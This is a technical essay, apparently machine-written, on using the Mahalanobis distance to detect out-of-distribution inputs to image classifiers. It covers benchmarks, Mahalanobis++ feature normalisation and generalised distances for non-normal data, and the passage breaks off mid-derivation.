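# Generalised Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with non-normal training data

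## Measuring distance from a distribution to detect unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model came from the distribution that produced the model's training data (in-distribution, or ID) or from another (out-of-distribution, or OOD). A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign one of those ten labels even to a photograph of a house number. If a detector flags the photograph, the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. One common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data, taking into account how widely the data spread in each direction. Computing the distance requires only a mean and a covariance matrix, but interpreting it in terms of probability requires the data to follow a normal distribution.

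Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, formally define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability mass falls in a region where the training distribution has almost none. Benchmarks mostly use a simpler rule, under which an image is OOD if it shows none of the classes the classifier learned. A blurred photograph of a dog is then still ID for a classifier of animals, even if the training set had no blurred photographs. Benchmark scores therefore reflect how well a detector identifies new kinds of object, rather than unfamiliar inputs in general.

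Detectors seldom compare raw pixels, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly all of them. They compare features: the vector of numbers that a trained network computes for an input, usually at the layer just before its class scores. The last layer multiplies this vector f by a weight vector w_c for each class c, adds a constant b_c, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

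P(class c | f) = exp(w_cᵀf + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_kᵀf + b_k)

The simplest detector takes the largest of these probabilities as the network's confidence and flags inputs for which it is low. This works to a degree, because OOD inputs generally produce less confident outputs, as *Igeood* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) notes in its review of earlier methods. But the probabilities must sum to one over the known classes, so they only indicate which class fits better than the rest. For example, a network might have a single feature z and two classes, A and B, with scores z and −z. If the training examples of class A lie near z = 2, they receive a probability of about 98% for that class. An input at z = 10, where there are no training examples, receives more than 99.999999%.

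However, *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) compared eleven detection methods across a large number of networks and found that many of the methods did not consistently improve on the softmax confidence baseline.

### Distance in units of spread

Let μ be the mean of a distribution in d dimensions and Σ its covariance matrix, whose diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates and whose other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point x from the distribution is

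D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the distance in 1936, prompted by the problem of comparing skulls from their measurements. In one dimension, it is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean.

Suppose the mean is 0 and the covariance is diag(9, 0.25), so the data have a standard deviation of 3 along the horizontal axis and 0.5 along the vertical. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 9/9 = 1 for the point (3, 0) and 4/0.25 = 16 for the point (0, 2). Although (0, 2) is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, it is four standard deviations away along the vertical axis, while (3, 0) is only one standard deviation away along the horizontal.

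The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix matter as much as the diagonal ones. If two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the origin in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 1.05 and 20. The second is much larger because the coordinates usually rise and fall together, and (1, −1) breaks that pattern. Checking one feature at a time would miss this, since each coordinate is only one standard deviation from its mean.

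The same quantity is an ordinary Euclidean distance in a transformed space. Define z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), where Σ^(−1/2) is the inverse of the symmetric square root of Σ. The squared length of z is

zᵀz = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ^(−1/2) Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ) = D²(x)

and the covariance of z is Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix. This transformation is called whitening: it shifts the data to the origin, removes the correlations and gives every direction unit variance. In the example with covariance diag(9, 0.25), whitening moves (3, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 2) to (0, 4). One consequence is that the units of the features do not matter. Any invertible linear change of coordinates, made to the data and the test point alike, leaves the distance as it was.

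### What normality adds

Nothing so far assumes a particular shape of distribution. The assumption comes in when someone wants to know how improbable a given distance is. The log-density of a normal distribution is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½ log det Σ − ½ D²(x)

The first two terms are the same for every x, so for normal data the log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance. Ordering inputs from smallest to largest distance therefore orders them from highest to lowest density.

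Whitening also gives the distribution of the squared distance D². If x is normal, the d coordinates of z are independent standard normal variables, and D² is the sum of their squares. By definition, this sum has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and variance 2d. In two dimensions, D² exceeds a value t with probability exp(−t/2). About 61% of samples from the example distribution would therefore have a larger D² than the point (3, 0), and about 0.03% would have a larger D² than (0, 2).

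Network features have far more dimensions. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 1,024 features. If these features were normally distributed, squared distances from the true mean would average 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, and 95% of samples would fall below roughly 1,100.

When the training data are not normal, a small Mahalanobis distance does not guarantee that an input resembles them. If half of a one-dimensional data set sits at −1 and half at +1, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. Every training point then has a distance of 1, while the empty midpoint has a distance of 0, so a detector with a single mean would treat the midpoint as the most familiar input. A classifier's features tend to cluster by class, which is one reason to give each class its own mean.

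### One mean per class and a shared covariance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built the detector that later work takes as its starting point. It is a post-hoc detector, meaning that it works on a finished network without retraining it. In its basic form the procedure is short:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record the feature vector f(x) of each.
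2. Average the vectors of each class c to obtain a class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from every vector the mean of its own class, and estimate one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences together. This is the shared covariance.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from its features to each class mean, and keep the smallest.
5. Reject the input as OOD if this smallest distance exceeds a threshold.

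The smallest squared distance is the Mahalanobis score; larger means more unfamiliar. (Papers often use its negative, so that larger means more familiar.)

The shared covariance has a theoretical motivation. Suppose that the features f of each class are normal with mean μ_c and a common covariance Σ, and that class c occurs with frequency π_c. Bayes' rule gives the class probabilities, and expanding −½(f − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(f − μ_c) produces a term −½fᵀΣ⁻¹f that is the same for every class and cancels. The result is exactly a softmax, with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c. From this, Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a softmax classifier might also be normal within each class. The inference is weak, because many other feature distributions lead to the same softmax. The Mahalanobis score keeps the cancelled term, which grows in magnitude as the features move far out in any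 direction, so it can add information that the softmax probabilities lose.

As experimental support, they showed that assigning test images to the nearest class mean by Mahalanobis distance was as accurate as the softmax on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (house numbers). So the class means are in the right places, but the test provides almost no evidence about how the data are distributed around them. Successful detection also doesn't seem to depend much on the classes. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of the score without any class information detected OOD inputs almost as well as the original. This is evidence against interpreting the score as a better measure of the network's confidence in its answer.

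### Thresholds and error rates

In practice, developers set the threshold using ID inputs held out of training, without any OOD examples. With 1,000 held-out inputs, they sort the scores and put the threshold at the 950th smallest, so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. Using scores from the training inputs would make the threshold too strict, because the means and the covariance already fit those inputs. If the features were exactly normal, the chi-squared distribution could guide the choice of threshold.

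FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar at this threshold, so lower is better. The name can mislead because the meaning of "false positive" depends on which group counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their false positives are ID inputs that the detector rejects.

AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

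Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, so a user has to account for that separately. Suppose that FPR95 is 17% and that one input in a hundred is OOD. Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector rejects 83 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so about six in seven rejections are false alarms.

### Added layers and perturbed inputs

Lee and colleagues added two steps to the basic score. First, they perturbed each input before scoring it, shifting every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction brings the features closer to the nearest class mean. They expected this to separate ID from OOD inputs more widely. Second, they computed a score at several layers of the network, each with its own means and covariance, and combined the scores in a weighted sum. They chose the weights by training a logistic regression on validation examples.

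Their results for a ResNet (a standard image network) trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, separate the contributions:

| Detector | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.53 | 89.88 |
| Mahalanobis score, last feature layer | 45.49 | 93.92 |
| The same with perturbed inputs | 7.74 | 98.30 |
| Several layers, inputs unperturbed | 8.55 | 98.37 |
| Several layers and perturbed inputs | 3.58 | 99.14 |

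The basic score clearly beat softmax confidence, but most of the improvement came from the additions, which involved tuning that few users could repeat. The validation examples included images from the same OOD set as the test, so the researchers had already tuned the detector on images of house numbers. When they instead tuned it on ID images and adversarial versions of them (images altered slightly to fool the classifier), the full method's FPR95 on this pair rose from 3.6% to 24.2%.

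When Zhang and colleagues tuned detectors on OOD images from categories that did not appear in the test, extra layers no longer helped. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the last layer alone reached an AUROC of 84.2% on OOD sets that resemble the training data and 89.7% on sets that differ greatly from it. Combining layers gave 60.4% and 73.9%. The last layer alone also did better on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. According to Müller and Hein, the field had moved to the last feature layer alone by 2025, and the plain Mahalanobis score now usually means the smallest distance at that layer.

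### Test sets

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they differ from it grossly. In the benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from the in-distribution data only in what they show, while far-OOD images also come from a visibly different domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and images of house numbers are far-OOD. This distinction is hard to draw for ImageNet-1K because its thousand classes cover so much, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how difficult they were for detectors. The near-OOD label on ImageNet-1K therefore partly reflects the performance of detectors in 2023.

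Their ImageNet near-OOD group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories, and NINCO. The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O.

NINCO was created because many of the older test sets contain ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common ImageNet test sets and found objects from the thousand ID classes in 59.5% of those from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard and 25.6% from Textures, but only 2.5% from the iNaturalist plants. A photograph filed under "striped", for example, may show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class. A detector that correctly accepts this image as ID is then marked wrong. When the researchers removed such images from four popular sets, the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis detector fell by more than that of softmax confidence, so the contamination had made the Mahalanobis detector's advantage look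 smaller than it was. For NINCO they checked every image by hand and kept 5,879, in 64 classes. These include northern elephant seals, which the ID class "sea lion" does not cover.

The contamination can make a low error rate misleading. If the 41.6% estimate for SSB-hard is about right, a perfect detector would still accept around 40% of its images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 33.1% on that set for the best of 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong recent classifier. This is lower than a perfect detector's rate, presumably because the detector rejects many images whose ID objects are small or in the background.

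Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder set from ImageNet's labelling errors, using 655 validation images that carry an ImageNet label but show something outside the thousand classes. With EVA02-L and a Mahalanobis score on rescaled features, FPR95 rises from 16.9% on NINCO to 65.0% on the new set, while AUROC falls only from 96.7% to 83.8%. A detector can therefore have an AUROC above 80% and still accept about two thirds of the unfamiliar inputs at the usual threshold. With 655 images, the sampling error on the 65.0% is below four percentage points either way, far too small to explain the difference between the two sets.

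The plain Mahalanobis score's performance on such sets depends heavily on the network that supplies the features. With the ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues used on ImageNet, its near-OOD AUROC was 55.4%, barely above chance, while softmax confidence reached 76.0%. The relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all training features, reached 77.0% with the same network. Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks on the five OpenOOD sets and found that the plain score did better on average than softmax confidence, with an FPR95 of 42.5% against 52.7%. However, the plain score's FPR95 ranged from 19.7% for EVA02-L to 95.5% for a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive objective. They attribute much of this variation to features that depart from the normal distribution with shared covariance that the score's probabilistic interpretation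 assumes.

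## How training features depart from normality and what normalisation repairs

The Mahalanobis score is based on a model in which the features of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes have the same covariance matrix. Normality implies that the contours of equal density around a class mean are ellipsoids, but many non-normal distributions also have ellipsoidal contours. Real features could therefore be far from normal while the distance remained a good guide to density.

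### Heavy tails and the ranking of inputs

An elliptical distribution is one whose density depends on x only through a squared distance:

p(x) = c · g((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here S is a matrix that sets the shape of the ellipsoids, c is a constant, and g is a function. If g is decreasing, a more distant point always has a lower density, so ordering points from nearest to farthest also orders them from highest density to lowest. The normal distribution is the case g(t) = exp(−t/2).

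The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance matrix Σ in place of S. For an elliptical distribution with finite variances, Σ is a multiple of S, so replacing S with Σ multiplies every squared distance by the same constant and does not change the ranking.

The condition on g matters because points spread over a hollow shell also have ellipsoidal contours, but their mean lies in empty space. The earlier data set split between −1 and +1 is such a shell in one dimension.

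The multivariate Student t distribution is an example of a distribution with heavy tails. A sample with ν degrees of freedom is a normal vector whose deviation from the mean has been multiplied by √(ν/w), where w is drawn from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. When w is small, the sample lands far from the mean.

Suppose that 1,024 features follow this distribution with ν = 5. The average squared Mahalanobis distance is still 1,024, because the average of (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) equals the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ for any distribution. But about 27% of samples exceed 1,100, compared with only 5% of normal samples, and the threshold would have to be about 2,700 to accept 95% of samples. A developer who set the threshold from the chi-squared distribution would therefore reject more than a quarter of ID inputs, whereas setting it from held-out ID inputs would give the intended rate. The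 ranking would be right in both cases.

This argument uses the true mean and covariance, but a developer has only estimates. Heavy tails make those estimates worse. The covariance estimate averages squared deviations, so a few extreme samples can dominate it.

With several classes, the shared covariance also matters. Suppose two equally common classes lie far apart on a line, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Their shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A point 4.5 units from the mean of the narrow class is 4.5 standard deviations out, where that class has almost no members. A point 4.5 units from the mean of the wide class is only 1.5 standard deviations out. Both points have a squared distance of 4.5²/5 = 4.05, so they get the same score. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs lies about 4.9 units from either mean, so the detector accepts both points. Nearly all the ID inputs it rejects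 belong to the wide class.

### Evidence from network features

Müller and Hein looked for such violations in a SwinV2-B network pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then trained further on the smaller ImageNet-1K. It classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but the FPR95 of its Mahalanobis score on NINCO is 58.2%. They compared it with a ViT-B16, a vision transformer trained with a tuned combination of image augmentation and regularisation known as augreg. The ViT is less accurate, at 84.5%, but its FPR95 is 31.3%.

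Their first check concerned the length (or norm) of the feature vector, ‖f‖. If f is normal with mean μ and covariance Σ, its squared length has

mean tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖² and variance Σᵢ (2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ)

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and μᵢ the coordinates of the mean along its eigenvectors. For 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length has the same chi-squared distribution as D², so the length itself stays within a few percent of 32.

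Feature lengths vary more when a few directions hold most of the variance. To allow for this, Müller and Hein drew samples from normal distributions with SwinV2-B's own class means and shared covariance. The lengths of these samples varied little, whereas the real feature lengths varied widely within and between classes and had heavy tails. In the augreg ViT, feature lengths were roughly as expected under a normal distribution.

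The second check used quantile plots. The researchers subtracted the class mean from each feature vector, pooled all the classes, scaled the values along a chosen direction to unit variance, and plotted their quantiles against those of a standard normal distribution. Normal data would give a straight line. Features from SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another vision transformer, had much heavier tails than a normal distribution, while those from the augreg ViT stayed close to the line.

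Müller and Hein present both checks as evidence against normality within classes. The checks don't fully support this conclusion, because unequal covariances could produce the same patterns. Pooling normal classes with different spreads creates heavy tails. With standard deviations of 1 and 3, the pooled and rescaled deviations have an average fourth power of 4.9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The checks are therefore evidence against the combined assumption of normality and a shared covariance, but they don't show which part fails.

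A third measurement addresses the shared covariance directly. For a class with covariance Σ_c, let

A_c = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_c − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

For a direction u of unit length in the whitened space, uᵀA_cu is the relative difference between the class's variance and the shared variance. Averaging its square over all directions gives

E[(uᵀA_cu)²] = (2 tr(A_c²) + (tr A_c)²) / (d(d + 2))

and the variance-deviation score is the average of this quantity over classes. If every class variance were 50% too large or too small in every direction, the score would be 0.5² = 0.25. SwinV2-B scores 0.26, so its class variances typically differ from the shared variance by about half. The augreg ViT scores 0.05, which corresponds to about 22%. Sampling error cannot explain even the lower figure: for normal data it would contribute about 2/n with n images per class, or less than 0.002 here. The better-behaved network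 also violates the assumption, only less.

Variation in length can cause both problems at once. Suppose that a class's feature vector is f = r·v, where r is a random length and v is a direction vector, independent of r, with mean m and covariance C. Then

Cov(f) = E[r²] C + Var(r) m mᵀ

A class with long vectors has a large covariance in every direction, and variation in length stretches each class along its own mean. Because the means point in different directions, no single covariance matrix can fit all the classes. Real features may not follow this simple model, but it explains why correcting for length is sensible.

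### Why short feature vectors pass as familiar

In SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis score rises with the length of the feature vector, for ID and OOD inputs alike. Müller and Hein found the same correlation in the other networks they examined, except the augreg ViT. OOD inputs with short feature vectors therefore tend to be mistaken for ID.

The reason is clearest if one shrinks a feature vector f by a factor α. Its squared distance from a class mean is

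D²(αf) = α² fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2α fᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

As α approaches zero, only the last term remains, which is the squared distance from the origin to the class mean. Scatter around the class mean gives training inputs an average squared distance of d, but a vector at the origin has no such scatter. If any class mean is within the threshold distance of the origin, the detector accepts the origin and everything near it.

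Müller and Hein tested this by rescaling SwinV2-B's features for the NINCO images while leaving the ID features unchanged. The detector rejected every OOD image when they doubled the feature lengths, and accepted every one when they halved the lengths or set the features to zero. Doubling or halving a vector doesn't change its direction, so length alone can determine whether the detector rejects an image.

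This also explains a failure that Bitterwolf and colleagues reported. They tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, including noise and uniform colours. These should be easy to reject, but Mahalanobis detectors often accepted them. Images with little variation tend to produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors.

On many networks, OOD photographs from NINCO have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, so a detector that rejected only short vectors would miss many of them.

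### Mahalanobis++

The remedy that Müller and Hein propose, Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature vector by its length:

f̂ = f / ‖f‖

Normalisation turns both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8). The rest of the procedure stays the same, using normalised features for both the training data and new inputs, and the step requires no tuning. Nearest-neighbour detectors already used normalised features, as did Mahalanobis detectors for networks trained with normalisation. Müller and Hein showed that normalisation also helps networks trained without it.

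Normalisation lowered the Mahalanobis distance's mean FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 ImageNet networks and the five OpenOOD test sets. The strongest competitor that does not use a Mahalanobis distance was ViM, which combines class scores with the part of the features outside their main directions. It averaged 41.9%. Normalisation reduced the mean from 62.5% to 52.9% on near-OOD sets and from 29.1% to 23.0% on far-OOD sets. On NINCO, it lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the augreg ViT's FPR95 without normalisation.

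The ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive objective, which fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, has a large influence on the mean. Without it, the average improvement would be about 6.6 percentage points instead of 7.6, which is still substantial.

The following networks, all pretrained on larger data sets, show how the change in FPR95 compares with the change in the variance-deviation score.

| Network | Variance deviation, plain | Variance deviation, normalised | Mean FPR95, plain (%) | Mean FPR95, normalised (%) |
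|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| EVA02-B14 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 25.5 | 21.0 |
| ViT-B16, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.08 | 43.2 | 28.1 |
| ViT-B16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B16, miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 47.1 | 30.4 |
| ViT-B16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7 | 28.3 |

Normalisation brings the class covariances closer together in every network in the table except the augreg ViT. But the deviation score is a poor predictor of detection. ConvNeXtV2-B has one of the highest deviation scores and the lowest plain FPR95, while the ViT labelled miil has a low deviation score and a high error rate. Normalisation also improves detection more for that ViT than for any other network, although its deviation score hardly changes, so better agreement with a shared covariance cannot fully explain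 the gains. Normalisation also removes the direct effect of feature length on the detection score, and Müller and Hein did not separate the two effects.

They also counted how many of the thousand ImageNet classes contributed to the 5% of ID test images that the SwinV2-B detector rejected. The count rose from 634 to 728 after normalisation. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so if rejections were random, about 920 classes would have at least one. Normalisation makes rejections less concentrated in particular classes, but a large imbalance remains.

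The covariance still matters after normalisation. Müller and Hein compared their score with cosine similarity, which uses only the angle between a feature vector and each class's representative vector. On NINCO with SwinV2-B, cosine similarity had an FPR95 of 45.9%, against 31.3% for Mahalanobis++, so discarding length accounts for only part of the improvement. The relative Mahalanobis score benefited less from normalisation, with its average FPR95 over the 44 networks falling from 41.8% to 38.9%. This may be because the distance it subtracts also grows with length, which already cancels some of the effect of length.

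### Where normalisation fails

Three of the 44 networks had a higher mean FPR95 after normalisation. Two are augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The base-size network rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and the large one from 21.0% to 23.9%. Their feature lengths were already well behaved, so normalisation had little to repair and may have discarded useful information.

Augreg training does not guarantee this good behaviour. The augreg2 network started from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoint as the base-size augreg ViT but was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It is slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its FPR95 without normalisation is more than twice as high, and normalisation lowers it only to 38.2%. Changes to fine-tuning can evidently cause damage that rescaling the features does not fully undo.

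The third exception is a ResNet-50, whose overall FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. It improved from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD sets but worsened from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD sets. A ResNet-101 shows the same split. For these networks, feature length seems to help detect images that differ greatly from the training data but hinder detection of similar ones.

Müller and Hein count a network as failing one of their 17 synthetic tests when its FPR95 is at least 10%. Their main comparison covers a ConvNeXtV2, a SwinV2 and a CLIP-trained ViT, which failed 5, 10 and 14 tests with plain features and none with normalised ones. Across all 39 networks, normalisation reduced failures from 354 to 129 out of 663, but 20 networks still failed at least one test. A DeiT3-B16 trained only on ImageNet-1K went from 14 failures to 15. Most of the remaining failures come from networks without pretraining on a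 larger data set. Short vectors therefore explain many of the failures on simple images, but some networks must also map these images to directions that resemble those of real classes.

### Normalised features cannot be exactly normal

Müller and Hein's quantile plots are closer to a straight line after normalisation, which they describe as a better fit to the normal model. The fit cannot be exact, because every normalised vector lies on a sphere of radius 1, while a normal distribution with nonzero variance gives some probability to regions arbitrarily far from its mean.

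Plots of single directions barely show whether a vector's length varies as it would under a normal distribution. Suppose a vector is spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, so its length never varies. The average fourth power of one coordinate is 3/(d(d + 2)), compared with 3/d² for a normal variable with the same variance. In 1,024 dimensions the two differ by about 0.2%, so each coordinate would look normal in a quantile plot.

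Normalisation also does not ensure ellipsoidal contours, because the features of a class occupy a curved patch of the sphere and their density within it can take any shape. The case for Mahalanobis++ therefore rests on its test results.

### Choosing how much length counts

Dividing by the full length is one point on a scale. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, put an adjustable exponent on the length:

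φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

The direction stays the same and the new length is ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 gives the plain features and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. If two vectors have lengths 4 and 16, β = 0.5 changes their lengths to 2 and 4, so the longer is twice the length of the shorter instead of four times. With β = −1 the lengths become 16 and 256, and with β = 2 they become 1/4 and 1/16, which reverses their order. Janiak and colleagues describe values above 1 as a strong contraction, but the reversal seems more important.

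Their formula for distances after the transformation shows what β controls. For a small change in z, the squared distance moved is

‖z‖^(2(1−β)) · [(1 − β)² (dr/r)² + dθ²]

where dr/r is the relative change in length and dθ the change in angle. Compared with angles, relative differences in length count |1 − β| times as much as they did before.

To choose β without any OOD examples, Janiak and colleagues use two properties of the training features. One is the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary near a point. They estimate it from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

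LID(z) = −[ (1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ / r_k) ]⁻¹

When the data locally fill m dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows like r^m, so the ratios (rⱼ/r_k)^m are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The average of −log(rⱼ/r_k) is therefore close to 1/m, and the estimator inverts it to recover m. For points scattered evenly over a plane and k = 50, the formula gives about 2.1. The reported estimates also use k = 50 and are averaged over the data set.

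The other property is the spectral slope, which is the slope s of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the shared covariance's eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, so that log λᵢ ≈ a + s·i. A steeper slope means that the within-class variance is concentrated in fewer directions. With |s| = 0.005, for example, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of about 150 over 1,000 dimensions.

Across networks with plain features, a lower product m·|s| of intrinsic dimension and slope correlates with a lower FPR95, and so with better detection. Janiak and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which classes must be compact when the data have few local directions but can be more diffuse when they have many. This trade-off is a reason to consider the two properties together, but it does not explain why a low product should improve detection. They also read a steep slope as a sign of tight classes,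 which would seem to favour a higher product.

To choose β, Janiak and colleagues compute m·|s| over a grid of β values between −2 and 2 and pick the interior value where the product differs most from the average of its values at the two endpoints. For most networks the curve rises and then falls, so the rule picks its maximum. This is also puzzling, because a low product is the better sign when comparing networks. They acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not determine the best β for a single network.

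They look for a mechanism in the variance of log D² among ID inputs, which measures how unstable the score is. They approximate this variance by a weighted sum of log m, |s| and a measure of how far the log eigenvalues depart from a straight line. As β changes, the approximation's rank correlation with the true variance has a median of 0.54 and an interquartile range of 0.67. This is modest support for the mechanism, given that they fitted the three weights separately for each network, so the rule is best judged by its results.

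### Why the later study finds a smaller gain

Across 12 networks and the same five test sets, Janiak and colleagues report a mean FPR95 of 37.2% with plain features, 36.0% with full normalisation (β = 1) and 35.3% with the chosen β. Full normalisation therefore lowers mean FPR95 by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 7.6 in the 44-network study.

The choice of networks explains part of the difference. All 12 are transformers, and three are augreg ViTs, including the two that normalisation made worse in the earlier study. None is a SwinV2, a ConvNeXt or a contrastive ResNet, which were among the networks that gained most. When the researchers widened their own comparison to 21 networks, some not trained on ImageNet-1K labels, the gain from β = 1 grew to 2.8 points.

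But the two studies also disagree about the same networks. Seven of the 12 can be matched to checkpoints in the earlier study:

| Checkpoint | Müller and Hein, plain | Müller and Hein, β = 1 | Janiak and colleagues, plain | Janiak and colleagues, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16 augreg, ImageNet-1K only | 49.6 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| ViT-B16 augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| ViT-L16 augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 | 25.3 | 28.2 |
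| DeiT3-L16 | 34.9 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 34.2 |
| EVA02-B14 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 40.8 | 38.2 |
| ViT-B16 CLIP | 43.2 | 28.1 | 33.5 | 27.8 |
| ViT-L14 CLIP | 28.2 | 22.4 | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Mean FPR95 (%) | 32.6 | 28.8 | 35.3 | 34.2 |

On these seven checkpoints, normalisation gains 3.8 points in the earlier study and 1.1 in the later one. So the choice of networks accounts for roughly half of the gap, and differences in procedure account for much of the rest. Even without normalisation, the two studies' scores differ by as much as 15 points, for EVA02-B14. Since the weights and test sets are the same, the likely causes are differences in how the two groups prepared the images, extracted the features or estimated the covariance. For each of the seven checkpoints, normalisation changes the score in the same direction in both studies, which is some reassurance that its effect is consistent.

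Choosing β improves on β = 1 by an average of 0.7 points over the 12 networks, but more than two thirds of that gain comes from the two augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k. For these two, the chosen β brings FPR95 back to within 0.1 points of its value with plain features. The average gain over the other ten networks is about 0.2 points. The chosen β can also perform worse than β = 1. For a large EVA02 network in the wider comparison, FPR95 was 37.0% with plain features, 37.8% with β = 1 and 40.2% with the chosen β.

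Janiak and colleagues found that the β giving the lowest FPR95 varied between OOD test sets as well as between networks. A developer cannot tell from training data which kind of unfamiliar input a detector will meet, so no rule based on that data alone can always pick the best β. For a network whose feature lengths vary widely, β = 1 is a reasonable default. If the lengths are already stable, as in the augreg ViTs, unnormalised features may do better. A developer can check how much the lengths vary using only ID data.

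## Definitions of a Mahalanobis distance for non-normal distributions

Instead of normalising the features to suit the Mahalanobis distance, we can keep the features and adapt the distance to their distribution. There are several definitions that do this, and completely different inputs can count as unfamiliar depending on which one is used, so it helps to decide first what a generalised Mahalanobis distance should do.

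A generalised Mahalanobis distance should equal the ordinary one when the data are normal. It should also stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, which *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection* (2024) counts among the important properties of the classical distance. The choice of coordinates for network features is arbitrary, because replacing every feature vector f with Af and every weight vector w_c with (A⁻¹)ᵀw_c leaves all the class scores unchanged.

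The distance should order inputs sensibly but, unlike numbers on a line, points in two or more dimensions have no natural order. *Distribution and Quantile Functions, Ranks, and Signs in dimension d* (Hallin, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) argues that any useful order has to come from the distribution itself. For detection, it is reasonable to require that an input surrounded by training data have a smaller distance than one in a region with little or no training data.

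Finally, a developer must be able to use a finite sample to compute the distance, even for inputs far from every training point, because many of the inputs a detector should catch lie there.

### Density relative to its peak

For normal data, the squared distance is twice the drop in log-density between the mean and x. Replacing the mean with the mode m, the point of highest density, extends this to other distributions:

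d²(x) = 2 log[f(m) / f(x)]

A linear change of coordinates y = Ax divides the density by |det A| everywhere, and the factor cancels in the ratio. (A nonlinear change rescales the density by different amounts in different places, so it does alter the distance.)

Consider an equal mixture of N(−4, 1) and N(4, 1). Its mean is 0 and its variance is 17. The ordinary squared distance is therefore 0 at the empty midpoint and 16/17, or about 0.94, at the centre of either component. The density at the midpoint is φ(4), where φ is the standard normal density, and the density at the two peaks is about ½φ(0). This gives

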